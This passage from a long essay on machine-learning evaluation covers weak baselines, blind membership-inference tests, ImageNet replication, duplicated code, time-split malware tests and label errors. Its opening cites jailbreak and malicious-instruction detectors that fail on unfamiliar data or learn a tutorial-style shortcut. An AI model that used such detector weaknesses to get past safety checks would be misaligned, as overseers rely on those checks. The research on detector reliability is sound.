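Wang and colleagues ran Naive Bayes only on test cases from the same sources as its training cases, not on the unfamiliar collections. Its near-tie with the probes therefore shows that this test is easy or contains shortcuts, but not that word counts would match the probes elsewhere.

A simple baseline may do much better on some tasks than on others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a word-count classifier on several tasks and measured its AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). The word counts reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and on "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Those scores left little room for a better method to improve on them. Word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly, and on whether a text expresses a positive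 or negative opinion they reached 0.83, while a method using the model's internal states reached 0.97.

Two similar detectors can fail in opposite ways on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two detectors built from the same language model and trained to spot malicious instructions. One raised false alarms on 4.2 percent of harmless inputs but caught none of the directly harmful requests. The other caught 99.8 percent of attacks but also flagged 82.4 percent of harmless inputs.

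A probe and a word counter may also rely on the same shortcut and fail together. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined the words that mattered most to a word-count detector of harmful answers and found that the detector had mainly learned the style of a tutorial. In one setting, only 3 of 16 successful jailbreaks contained a typical tutorial phrase such as "start by" or "you should".

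Researchers can find out by running the simple baseline on the new cases as well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, trains probes and several text-only classifiers on the 450 requests in XSTest, then scores them all on 2,474 requests from other collections. One of the text-only classifiers uses only the number of characters in the request. If a probe beats the text-only classifiers on the new collections, neither vocabulary nor length can easily explain its lead.

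### Methods that never consult the model

How much a word counter can capture about harm is debatable, but in membership inference some baselines certainly lack the ability being tested. Membership inference means determining whether a particular text was in a language model's training data, for example in a copyright dispute or to check whether the data included a test's questions. The usual methods look for signs that the model was trained on the text, such as the model giving it an unusually high probability. A method that doesn't use the model can't detect such signs, so it can only guess if the training texts (members) and the other texts (non-members) are otherwise alike.

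*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested such "blind" methods on eight datasets. On every dataset, the blind method beat the best published method that did use the model. The figures below are percentages, and recall refers to the members.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published method | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Recall at 5% false alarms | 43.2 | 94.7 |
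| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Recall at 1% false alarms | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Recall at 1% false alarms | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI | Recall at 1% false alarms | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gutenberg | Recall at 1% false alarms | 18.8 | 55.1 |

WikiMIA's members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 finds 52.3 percent of the members, more than the best published method does. Using word counts raises that to 94.7 percent.

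Other datasets had subtler differences between members and non-members. The books in the Gutenberg set were matched by publication year, but Project Gutenberg had at some point changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". In LAION-MI, a collection of image captions, the non-members had been machine-translated into English, so stray Cyrillic letters remained almost exclusively in the members.

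Three of the eight leads are smaller than one point and may be noise. Two others depend on clues that a stricter test would remove. Without the prefaces, the blind method's recall on Gutenberg drops to 16.6 percent, and its AUC on BookMIA drops to 80.3 if no author appears in both its training and test cases. Both figures are below the published results, but a blind method still discredits a test if it clearly beats guessing. Guessing would find 1 percent of Gutenberg's members at the same false-alarm rate.

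Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations provide no evidence about whether models leak their training data. That is a fair judgment of the tests, but the published methods may still have detected some real traces of training data along with the dates and formatting, and the 43.2 percent on WikiMIA could reflect both. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether a blind method improves when it also gets the model's output, or by building a dataset without the date and formatting clues.

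Later researchers mostly tried to build better datasets. Das and colleagues recommended using models whose developers had set aside a random part of the data before training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using copies of a model saved partway through training. Texts the model had seen by then are members, and texts it would see later are non-members, so both come from the same pool. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, used models with fully public training data and controlled for such differences between members and non-members. The best of 18 methods reached an AUC of 0.68, while the best published AUC on WikiMIA is 0.84. The models and texts differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the dates contributed to the WikiMIA score. But when Shi, Xiang and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs shifted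 by up to 0.42.

Researchers still create and use flawed datasets. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several newer datasets and found severe differences between members and non-members in most. Because there are few alternatives for testing OpenAI's closed models, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) still used WikiMIA and an updated version that probably has the same fault.

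### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes

A simple baseline can also show whether adding an elaborate component improves a simpler method. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites a language model's hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature stands for a recognisable concept, such as living rooms or Italy. If so, a probe trained on these features might need fewer examples than one trained on the raw hidden state.

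Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse-autoencoder probes improve on ordinary methods, using 113 datasets with two categories each. They imagined a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, which adds up the numbers in the hidden state with learned weights. For each dataset, the practitioner would pick the method that did best on the validation cases, and the researchers recorded that method's AUC on the test cases. They then repeated the procedure with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options, so any increase in AUC is what the probes add for someone who already has the other methods.

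With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because the probe that does best on the validation cases sometimes does worse on the test. The researchers then made the problems harder, with as few as two training examples or categories of very uneven size, and again found no meaningful average gain. They also tried wrong training labels and test cases unlike the training cases. Validation results are unreliable under those conditions, so they compared the autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average.

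The autoencoder seemed more useful when the baseline was weaker. At first, the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2 percent of datasets. That rose to 19.6 percent, on a sample of 60 datasets, when the researchers let the autoencoder probes combine information from the whole text instead of using only its last token. It fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported an advantage for autoencoder probes, but they used a single dataset and a type of whole-text baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly.

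*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, accepts that the baseline matters but warns against using it to explain every positive result, since the studies also differ in their features and classifiers. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same weakness in artificial data whose true features are known. Ordinary probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, and the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the two approaches tied at 92.21 on eight datasets where the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts.

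Methods with the same average accuracy can still differ in which examples they get right. One of the 113 datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and many of its labels are doubtful. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on the right answers. Judged by those votes, one autoencoder feature was about as accurate overall as logistic regression. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote differed from the official label, so it must have been somewhat less accurate on the rest.

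### The share of the gain and the share of the errors

A simple method that falls short of an elaborate one may still come very close. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, measure how close with what they call simple baseline strength:

$$\text{simple baseline strength} = \frac{M_{\text{simple}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}.$$

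M is each method's score, and "deep" refers to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A strength of 0 means the simple method does no better than a trivial baseline, and a strength of 1 means it matches the deep learning method.

One study collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a deep-learning method. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote a baseline for each task, with 30 minutes of computing time and no pretrained models. The median strength was 95.5 percent and the mean 85.7 percent. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published method.

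Some of these baselines were not very simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used a neural-network library and 85 used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The results therefore show what half an hour of standard methods can achieve, rather than a crude method. Claude could also read the published score for most tasks. Another 23 attempts produced no score, and counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6 percent but leaves the median unchanged. The strength was below 50 percent on six tasks, all of which provided raw data, such as molecular sequences or atom positions, instead of ready-made tables of features.

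Suppose a trivial baseline scores 50 percent, a simple method 97 and a deep one 99.3. The simple method achieves 47 points of the deep method's 49.3-point gain over the baseline, or 95 percent. But the deep method makes 7 errors per 1,000 cases where the simple one makes 30, so it removes 77 percent of the simple method's errors. The 2.3-point difference between the two methods is a small part of the gain over the baseline but a large part of the 3 points of error that the simple method left.

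If the developers attribute their 99.3 percent to the depth of their network, the 95 percent is the relevant figure, because nearly all of the improvement over guessing is possible without that depth. Someone choosing between the two classifiers should compare how many errors they make. The share of the gain also depends on the trivial baseline, which doesn't affect how many mistakes the user sees. The table applies both measures to this example and to three of Holte's datasets.

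| Example | Trivial | Simple | Elaborate | Share of the gain the simple method recovers | Share of its errors the elaborate method removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, even categories | 50.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 95% | 77% |
| Invented, one common category | 95.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 47% | 77% |
| Iris flowers | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 99.5% | 5% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 51% | 68% |

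The simple rule recovers nearly all of the gain on both irises and mushrooms. There is almost no reason to prefer the elaborate method for irises. But the simple rule misclassifies 16 in every 1,000 mushrooms, so the elaborate method is the better choice when someone plans to eat them.

Statisticians argued over this choice of measure twenty years earlier. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, calculated the same ratio for ten randomly chosen datasets. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest classification methods, which draws straight boundaries between categories, recovered at least 85 percent of the gain made by the best method he found in the literature. Hand concluded that the remaining gain was often too small to matter, because changes in the population, doubtful labels or a badly chosen measure of success could easily outweigh it.

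In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) read the same results as evidence of real progress. In more than half of Hand's examples, the old method made at least 45 percent more errors than the best one, and in one example it made nearly six times as many. He argued that if a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. He had never seen a problem where costs were proportional to Hand's ratio.

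Stine (2006), in a separate *Comment*, added that cutting errors from 8.3 to 1.4 percent, as in that extreme case, might be worth a lot of money. He also doubted that the first simple step always brings the largest gain, and constructed artificial data in which each new variable helps more than the last. This also happens in some real data. In Holte's contribution to the debate, which compares decision trees that test one attribute with trees that test up to two, the second test improved accuracy more than the first on 4 of 15 datasets.

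In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that both measures were right and suited different uses. He accepted the postal example, since handwriting changes little from year to year. Where populations change quickly, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold reduction in the error rate, from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. Suppose new conditions add 50 errors per 1,000 cases to each method in the invented example. The simple method then makes 80 errors and the deep method 57, so the deep method removes 29 percent of the errors instead of 77 percent. It still makes 23 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, but only if the new conditions affect both methods equally. Friedman saw no general reason to expect older methods to cope better with such changes.

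Hand's experience was with loans and fraud, where people's behaviour shifts and lenders change their policies. Lenders could earn a great deal from slightly better predictions and regularly try new methods, but they rarely adopt them. Hand took this as a sign that the older, simpler methods hold up better under those conditions.

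## Experiments that change the test set or its labels

Hand and Friedman disagreed about how well a low error rate holds up when the cases change, but experiments can measure this. Researchers take a classifier that already has a score, change the test set or its labels, and score the classifier again. Because the classifier is the same, any difference in score beyond sampling error comes from the change to the test.

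It is harder to tell which feature of the test changed the accuracy, because new cases can differ from old ones in several ways at once. Some experiments also change which cases are used for training, so researchers have to retrain the classifier and only the learning method stays the same.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from it, so they might have tuned their classifiers to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could.

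For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 images and picked the ones that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its "selection frequency". The grids also contained some original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. They then chose ten new images per category with selection frequencies similar to those of the originals, and removed mislabelled ones by hand.

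Every classifier did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, with the best classifier falling from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Sampling error on the 10,000 new ImageNet images is only about one point, much smaller than the drop. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, which nearly tripled its error rate.

The results don't fit well with the idea that accuracy fell on the new images because classifiers had been tuned to the old ones. If that were the cause, the most recent classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 more points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Reuse of the old images could still have added the same amount to every classifier's drop, which this comparison would not detect.

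Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, using ones that workers had picked more often.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70 percent of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
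| The ten most often picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three test sets came from one source and had correct labels, yet the same classifiers' average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. That is about the same as the gap between the best neural network in the study and one of the worst.

### A bias in the matching

The original images had an average selection frequency of 71 percent, so the matched set should have been no harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that it was harder, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often people would pick an image. Many Flickr search results are poor examples of their category, so if eight workers in ten picked a Flickr image, its true selection frequency is probably a little below 80 percent. The ImageNet photographs had already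 passed a similar selection, so their true frequencies tend to be higher than measured.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. Those fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

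They had 40 new workers judge each image. The workers picked the original images 85.2 percent of the time and the matched ones 80.7 percent. When the researchers repeated the matching with five of the old judgments per image instead of ten, the gap in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause. Weighting the new images to match the remeasured frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 judgments leave some noise, and a statistical correction for it cut the drop further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Other differences between the images, or tuning, could explain the rest.

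So about 8 of the 12 points came from an unintended difference in difficulty. The classifiers therefore weren't responsible for much of the gap, but their original accuracy is still no better as a guide to other people's photographs, which may differ from ImageNet by much more. In collections of files, the rules for which files to keep can also change the difficulty. Magika's test files had to be at least 16 bytes long, and a minimum of 500 bytes would probably have raised every tool's score on text.

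### The same ranking on a harder test

Although accuracies fell, the classifiers hardly changed places. The best one on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, in a near-tie with the winner, and the two weakest stayed at the bottom. The old and new accuracies also lie close to a straight line. The fit is best on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the line is

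$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v.$$

Four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers illustrate how differently the same change looks on different scales.

| Old accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | New errors for each old error | Probits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
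| 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

The best classifier lost the fewest points, but its errors multiplied the most. In probits, all four lost nearly the same amount.

Recht and colleagues sketch a model that would produce such a line, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy on the whole test is then

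$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average but vary just as much in difficulty, every classifier loses the same number of probits. A classifier with 99.3 percent accuracy that lost 0.45 probits would drop to 97.8 percent and make three times as many errors. No classifier in the study was that accurate, so this is an extrapolation.

The stable ranking suggests that comparisons between classifiers hold up better on a new test set than absolute scores. However, all these classifiers had learned from the same training images. Magika and `file` work in very different ways, so a new collection could be hard for one and easy for the other. A change of source can also lower scores far more than it did for the image classifiers, as happened with the probes that missed most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections.

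### Copies in the training set

Programmers often copy files from one project to another. If researchers split a collection of code at random, copies of the same file can land in both the training and the test set, and a classifier can label the test copy by memorizing the training copy.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, searched ten collections of code for near-duplicates, files that share most of their names and literal values. If 40 percent of the files were randomly assigned to the test set, between 6 and 78 percent of test files would have a near-duplicate in training, depending on the collection, with a median of 24 percent. In one large Java collection, splitting by project instead of by file reduced that share from 24.1 to 8.9 percent.

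He then scored trained models on test sets with and without these copies. A model that predicts the next word or symbol in a JavaScript program was right 55.1 percent of the time with the copies and 49.1 percent without them. On names that programmers had made up, which are the hardest to guess, its accuracy fell from 17.7 to 8.6 percent. Larger models gained more from the copies because they can memorise more, so copies can also distort a ranking of models.

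Allamanis argues that whether to remove copies from a test set depends on whether they occur in the intended use. A mail service receives the same popular files repeatedly, so a test with a natural share of copies predicts its accuracy better than a test with none. A programmer typing new code does not benefit from a model's accuracy on copies, so a test for that use should leave them out.

When accuracy is 99.3 percent, excluding test files that have copies in training can raise the error rate only by a limited amount, which depends on how common the copies are. Suppose 24 percent of the test files have a copy in training and the classifier gets all of those right. Its 7 errors per 1,000 files then fall on the other 760, for an error rate of 0.92 percent. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, a random split would leave 75 percent of test images with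 a near-duplicate in training. If a classifier got all of those right, an overall error rate of 0.7 percent would mean 2.8 percent on the rest.

Such overlap occurs in published test sets too. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports overlap of 36 to 51 percent in the official splits of three collections. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports that 41 of the 128 datasets in a standard time-series archive have test sets that are not independent of their training sets.

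For Magika's random split of files, results from the Java and JavaScript collections suggest a correction like the one from 0.7 to 0.92 percent. That correction would account only for copied files. Files from one project also have features in common, such as the same licence notice at the top, and only a split by project removes the advantage this gives the classifier.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

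A random split also mixes old cases with new ones. This matters most for malware, because malware writers keep changing their programs and release many variants of each. After a random split, the training set is likely to include a variant of almost every program in the test set. In real use, a detector has to classify programs written after its training.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published malware detectors on about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10 percent of them malicious. With random splits, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Part of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, which covered one year instead of three. But in a test on apps older than the training data, the scores were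 0.76 and 0.49, so apps newer than the training data do seem to be harder to classify than older ones.

A high share of malware in the test set could hide the problem. When 90 percent of the apps in both the training and test sets were malware, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even on later apps, but a rule that calls every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same test.

A time-ordered split can lower scores a lot or only a little. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), which sorts malicious apps into types, average accuracy fell from 74.9 percent with a random split to 56.4 percent with a time-ordered one. *AsmRAG* (2026) divides its test files into four periods, and the F1 score of an older detector falls only from 0.948 in the first to 0.905 in the last, about a year later. The date of the split also affects the result, so *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) recommends averaging over several dates.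 Even regular retraining may not solve the problem, according to *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) gives a counterexample from programs that look for attacks in network traffic. One detector caught 100 percent of attacks with a random split and 99.5 percent with a time-ordered one, but the training data still included every type of attack. When one type was left out of training, the same detector caught only 76 percent of attacks of that type on average.

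File formats are probably more like this case than like malware, because they change slowly and nobody redesigns PDF to escape detection. Testing Magika on files newer than its training data might therefore lower its accuracy only slightly on established formats. The drop could be larger for new languages and new variants of configuration files, and a random split doesn't measure it.

### Difficulty and ability

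In the model by Recht and colleagues, difficulty belongs to an image and skill to a classifier. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates both from a table of which classifier got which case right. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, use a version in which a classifier gets a case right with probability

$$P = \frac{c + e^{a(\theta-b)}}{1 + e^{a(\theta-b)}}.$$

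Here θ is the classifier's ability and b is the difficulty of the case. The discrimination a determines how sharply the case separates strong classifiers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. A computer searches for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

Cardoso and colleagues give an example with five people and five questions. Three people have three right answers each, but their estimated scores are 3.46, 3.17 and 3.06. The person with the highest score missed the hardest question but correctly answered three questions with high discrimination, which count for more as evidence of ability.

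In a standard collection of classification datasets, the method rated only 15 percent as truly challenging, and half of the datasets were about as useful for comparing classifiers as the whole collection. The method can also reveal faulty cases. A case has negative discrimination if strong classifiers fail it more often than weak ones do, and its label may then be wrong.

These difficulties hold only for the kind of classifier that produced the table. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, rated images by how many of twelve classifiers got them right, then tested a thirteenth classifier and some people. That classifier's accuracy rose one for one with the rating, while people's rose by only 0.08 for each unit. People did worse than the classifiers overall, but better on the images that the classifiers disagreed about most.

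Changes to a test set that make it harder for some image classifiers tend to make it harder for others too. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background, with a different background for each kind of object. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, which put trucks on the sea and airplanes in front of buildings. He then tested other classifiers on new photographs. For the 14 whose accuracy barely changed because of the pasting itself, average accuracy was 50.3 percent with random pairings and 43.7 percent with the pairing that was hardest for the first 20.

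Trucks on the sea and airplanes in front of buildings accounted for much of this drop, which was only about 3 points without those objects and backgrounds. When one classifier was reliably more accurate than another, the order never reliably reversed on the hardest pairing, so here too the ranking was more stable than the accuracy.

### Choosing cases because a system failed them

Li used different classifiers to select the test and to measure accuracy on it, because the worst of many pairings looks worse than it really is. The problem is more severe when developers build a hard test from one system's failures. Suppose two classifiers each label 993 of 1,000 files correctly and share three errors. On the seven files that the first got wrong, the first scores zero by construction and the second scores 57 percent. A test built from the second classifier's failures would reverse these scores,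 although the two are equally accurate on the full set.

Choosing cases that a third classifier got wrong is fairer, but it still puts whichever classifier is more similar to the third at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues found that learned classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so a test made of one learned classifier's failures would probably understate the accuracy of other learned classifiers relative to a rule-based tool like `file`.

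A classifier is also marked wrong when its answer is right but the label is wrong, so mislabelled images are overrepresented among its errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, using a recent relabelling in which 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that one common classifier got wrong, 28 percent had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the share was 61 percent. Only 11 percent of these 1,892 images showed a single object and had a correct label, which is what a developer would want in a hard test.

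This has affected published tests. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a particular classifier could not classify correctly at any of 324 zoom settings. About half of them come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32 percent of those had no correct label. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. In a small check of that set, about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet. Human review after the selection therefore seems to help a lot.

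### Checking the labels

Wrong labels are common in ordinary test sets too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check the flagged labels. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average. The true share could be higher because people checked only those labels. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models on these test sets.

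Later, more thorough checks found more label errors and some changes in how models rank. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, produced the relabelling that Guo used. Trained annotators went through all 50,000 images and marked every object that a viewer would notice immediately. About 12 percent of the old labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from several categories. The table gives the accuracy of some models on images with at least one valid label.

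| Model | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74 | 88.99 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82 | 88.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 |

EfficientNetV2 scored higher than both SigLIP2 models on the old labels but lower than both on the new ones. The new scoring counts any object in the picture as a correct answer, which raises scores somewhat, but the SigLIP2 models also scored higher than EfficientNetV2 on images with only one valid label.

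EVA-02 gained almost nothing from the correction because it had repeated many of the wrong labels. According to the published figures, 4,150 of the 48,114 images in this comparison had a wrong old label. EVA-02 was right on about 42,570 of the others, but its old score means that it matched the old label on about 43,940 images in total. It must therefore have repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150, or about a third. It had presumably learned the ImageNet labellers' habits from its training data.

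*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a collection of scanned pages labelled with 16 categories such as letters and invoices. The best reported accuracy is 98.8 percent, but about 10.5 percent of the collection's labels are wrong. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels, that classifier must have repeated almost nine out of ten of them. Many of the errors are systematic, so a classifier can learn them. For example, 31.3 percent of the pages labelled as letters have the wrong label. The classifier may also have memorized some errors, because 35.2 percent of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set.

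Larson and Leach corrected the labels, removed the duplicates and fixed other faults, such as stamped identification codes that reveal a page's category. They then retrained 13 classifiers, and the best reached 96.5 percent accuracy. All 13 scored higher than before, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, so the gain from cleaner data outweighed the loss of the shortcuts.

In some fields, correcting the test set changes the ranking of systems considerably. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares systems that turn questions into database queries. The systems' rankings on a sample of questions before and after correction were only weakly correlated.

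### The limit near 100 percent

Suppose a test set of 1,000 files has 5 wrong labels. A perfect classifier would disagree with those 5 labels and score 99.5 percent. Now suppose another classifier scores 99.3 percent, which means it disagrees with 7 labels. If those 7 include all 5 wrong labels, it made only 2 real errors, and its true error rate is 0.2 percent. If it repeats all 5 wrong labels, those are errors that the score misses, and the 7 disagreements are real errors too, so its true error rate is 1.2 percent. Someone would have to check the labels to find out which rate is correct.

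The classifier with the slightly higher measured accuracy can therefore be the less accurate of the two. In the next example, 50 of 10,000 files have wrong labels, and on those files each classifier gives either the right answer or the same wrong answer as the label.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 9,950 correctly labelled files | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong labels repeated, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
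| Apparent errors | 70 | 40 |
| Apparent accuracy | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| True errors | 20 | 70 |
| True accuracy | 99.8% | 99.3% |

B is more likely than A to be a learned classifier whose training labels came from the same source as the test labels, as Magika's did. The resulting advantage can't exceed the share of wrong labels, but it could easily determine which of two learned classifiers scores higher when their accuracies are 99.3 and 99.6 percent.

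Wrong labels make improvements look smaller, even when no classifier repeats them. If one classifier has a true error rate of 0.4 percent and another has 0.2 percent, the second makes half as many errors. But if 0.5 percent of the labels are wrong, the measured rates are 0.9 and 0.7 percent, and the second seems to remove only 22 percent of the errors. CIFAR-10 is already close to the point where wrong labels obscure improvements this way. According to Guo, 0.8 percent of its test labels differ from the answer most people give, and the best classifier he tested also misses 0.8 percent.

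Deciding which of two classifiers is better requires checking only the files on which they give different answers, because a corrected label helps or hurts both equally where they agree. A and B differ on at most 110 files, since at least one of them must disagree with the label whenever they differ. Measuring B's true error rate takes much more work, because its 40 hidden errors are spread among the 9,960 files it seems to have got right. A random sample of 250 of those files would contain about one hidden error.

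Developers who check only their own classifier's apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it. The same is true if they accept corrected labels but still give credit for the old ones. When Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard this way, the best model's accuracy rose by 8 points. It rose by 1 point when he accepted only objects that were really in the picture and left out pictures without any valid label.

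## Reviews of many published evaluations

Experiments on single classifiers have shown that weak baselines, selected test sets and shortcuts in the data can inflate a reported accuracy. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers tend to experiment where they already suspect a problem. Reviewers can estimate how common each fault is by checking many published evaluations against the same criteria. If they also record the results, they can estimate how much better a fault makes a method look.

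### Clearly sick and clearly healthy people

Medical researchers encountered this problem first. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen that seemed to detect bowel cancer. Levels of the antigen were high in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and much lower in healthy people. When later studies included patients with earlier-stage cancers and patients with other bowel diseases, the test's accuracy "plummeted", and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis.

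According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, Ransohoff and Feinstein described this spectrum effect in 1978, and others later called it "spectrum bias". The extreme case is a study that recruits people with a certain diagnosis and, separately, a group of healthy controls. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that this design inflates a test's measured accuracy because the patients tend to be the sickest, which raises recall, and the controls tend to be the healthiest, which lowers the false-alarm rate. They add that developers of medical AI still commonly use this design for a first test because it is convenient.

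Lijmer and colleagues (1999) estimated the size of the effect from 184 studies, which contained 218 evaluations of medical tests. Only 15 of the 218 met all eight of their quality criteria. A review in 2006 took 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses (a meta-analysis pools several studies of one question) and found only one study with no design fault. Both reviews compared studies of the same test with each other, using the odds ratio that gave 45 for Finley's tornado forecasts. With recall r and false-alarm rate a, this diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is

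$$\text{DOR} = \frac{r/(1-r)}{a/(1-a)}.$$

The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a certain fault divided by the diagnostic odds ratio in studies without it. A value above 1 means the fault makes tests look better.

| Feature of the study | Review | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) | What a reported 90 percent would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and controls recruited separately | 1999 | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 84 |
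| Severe cases and healthy controls | 2006 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 80 |
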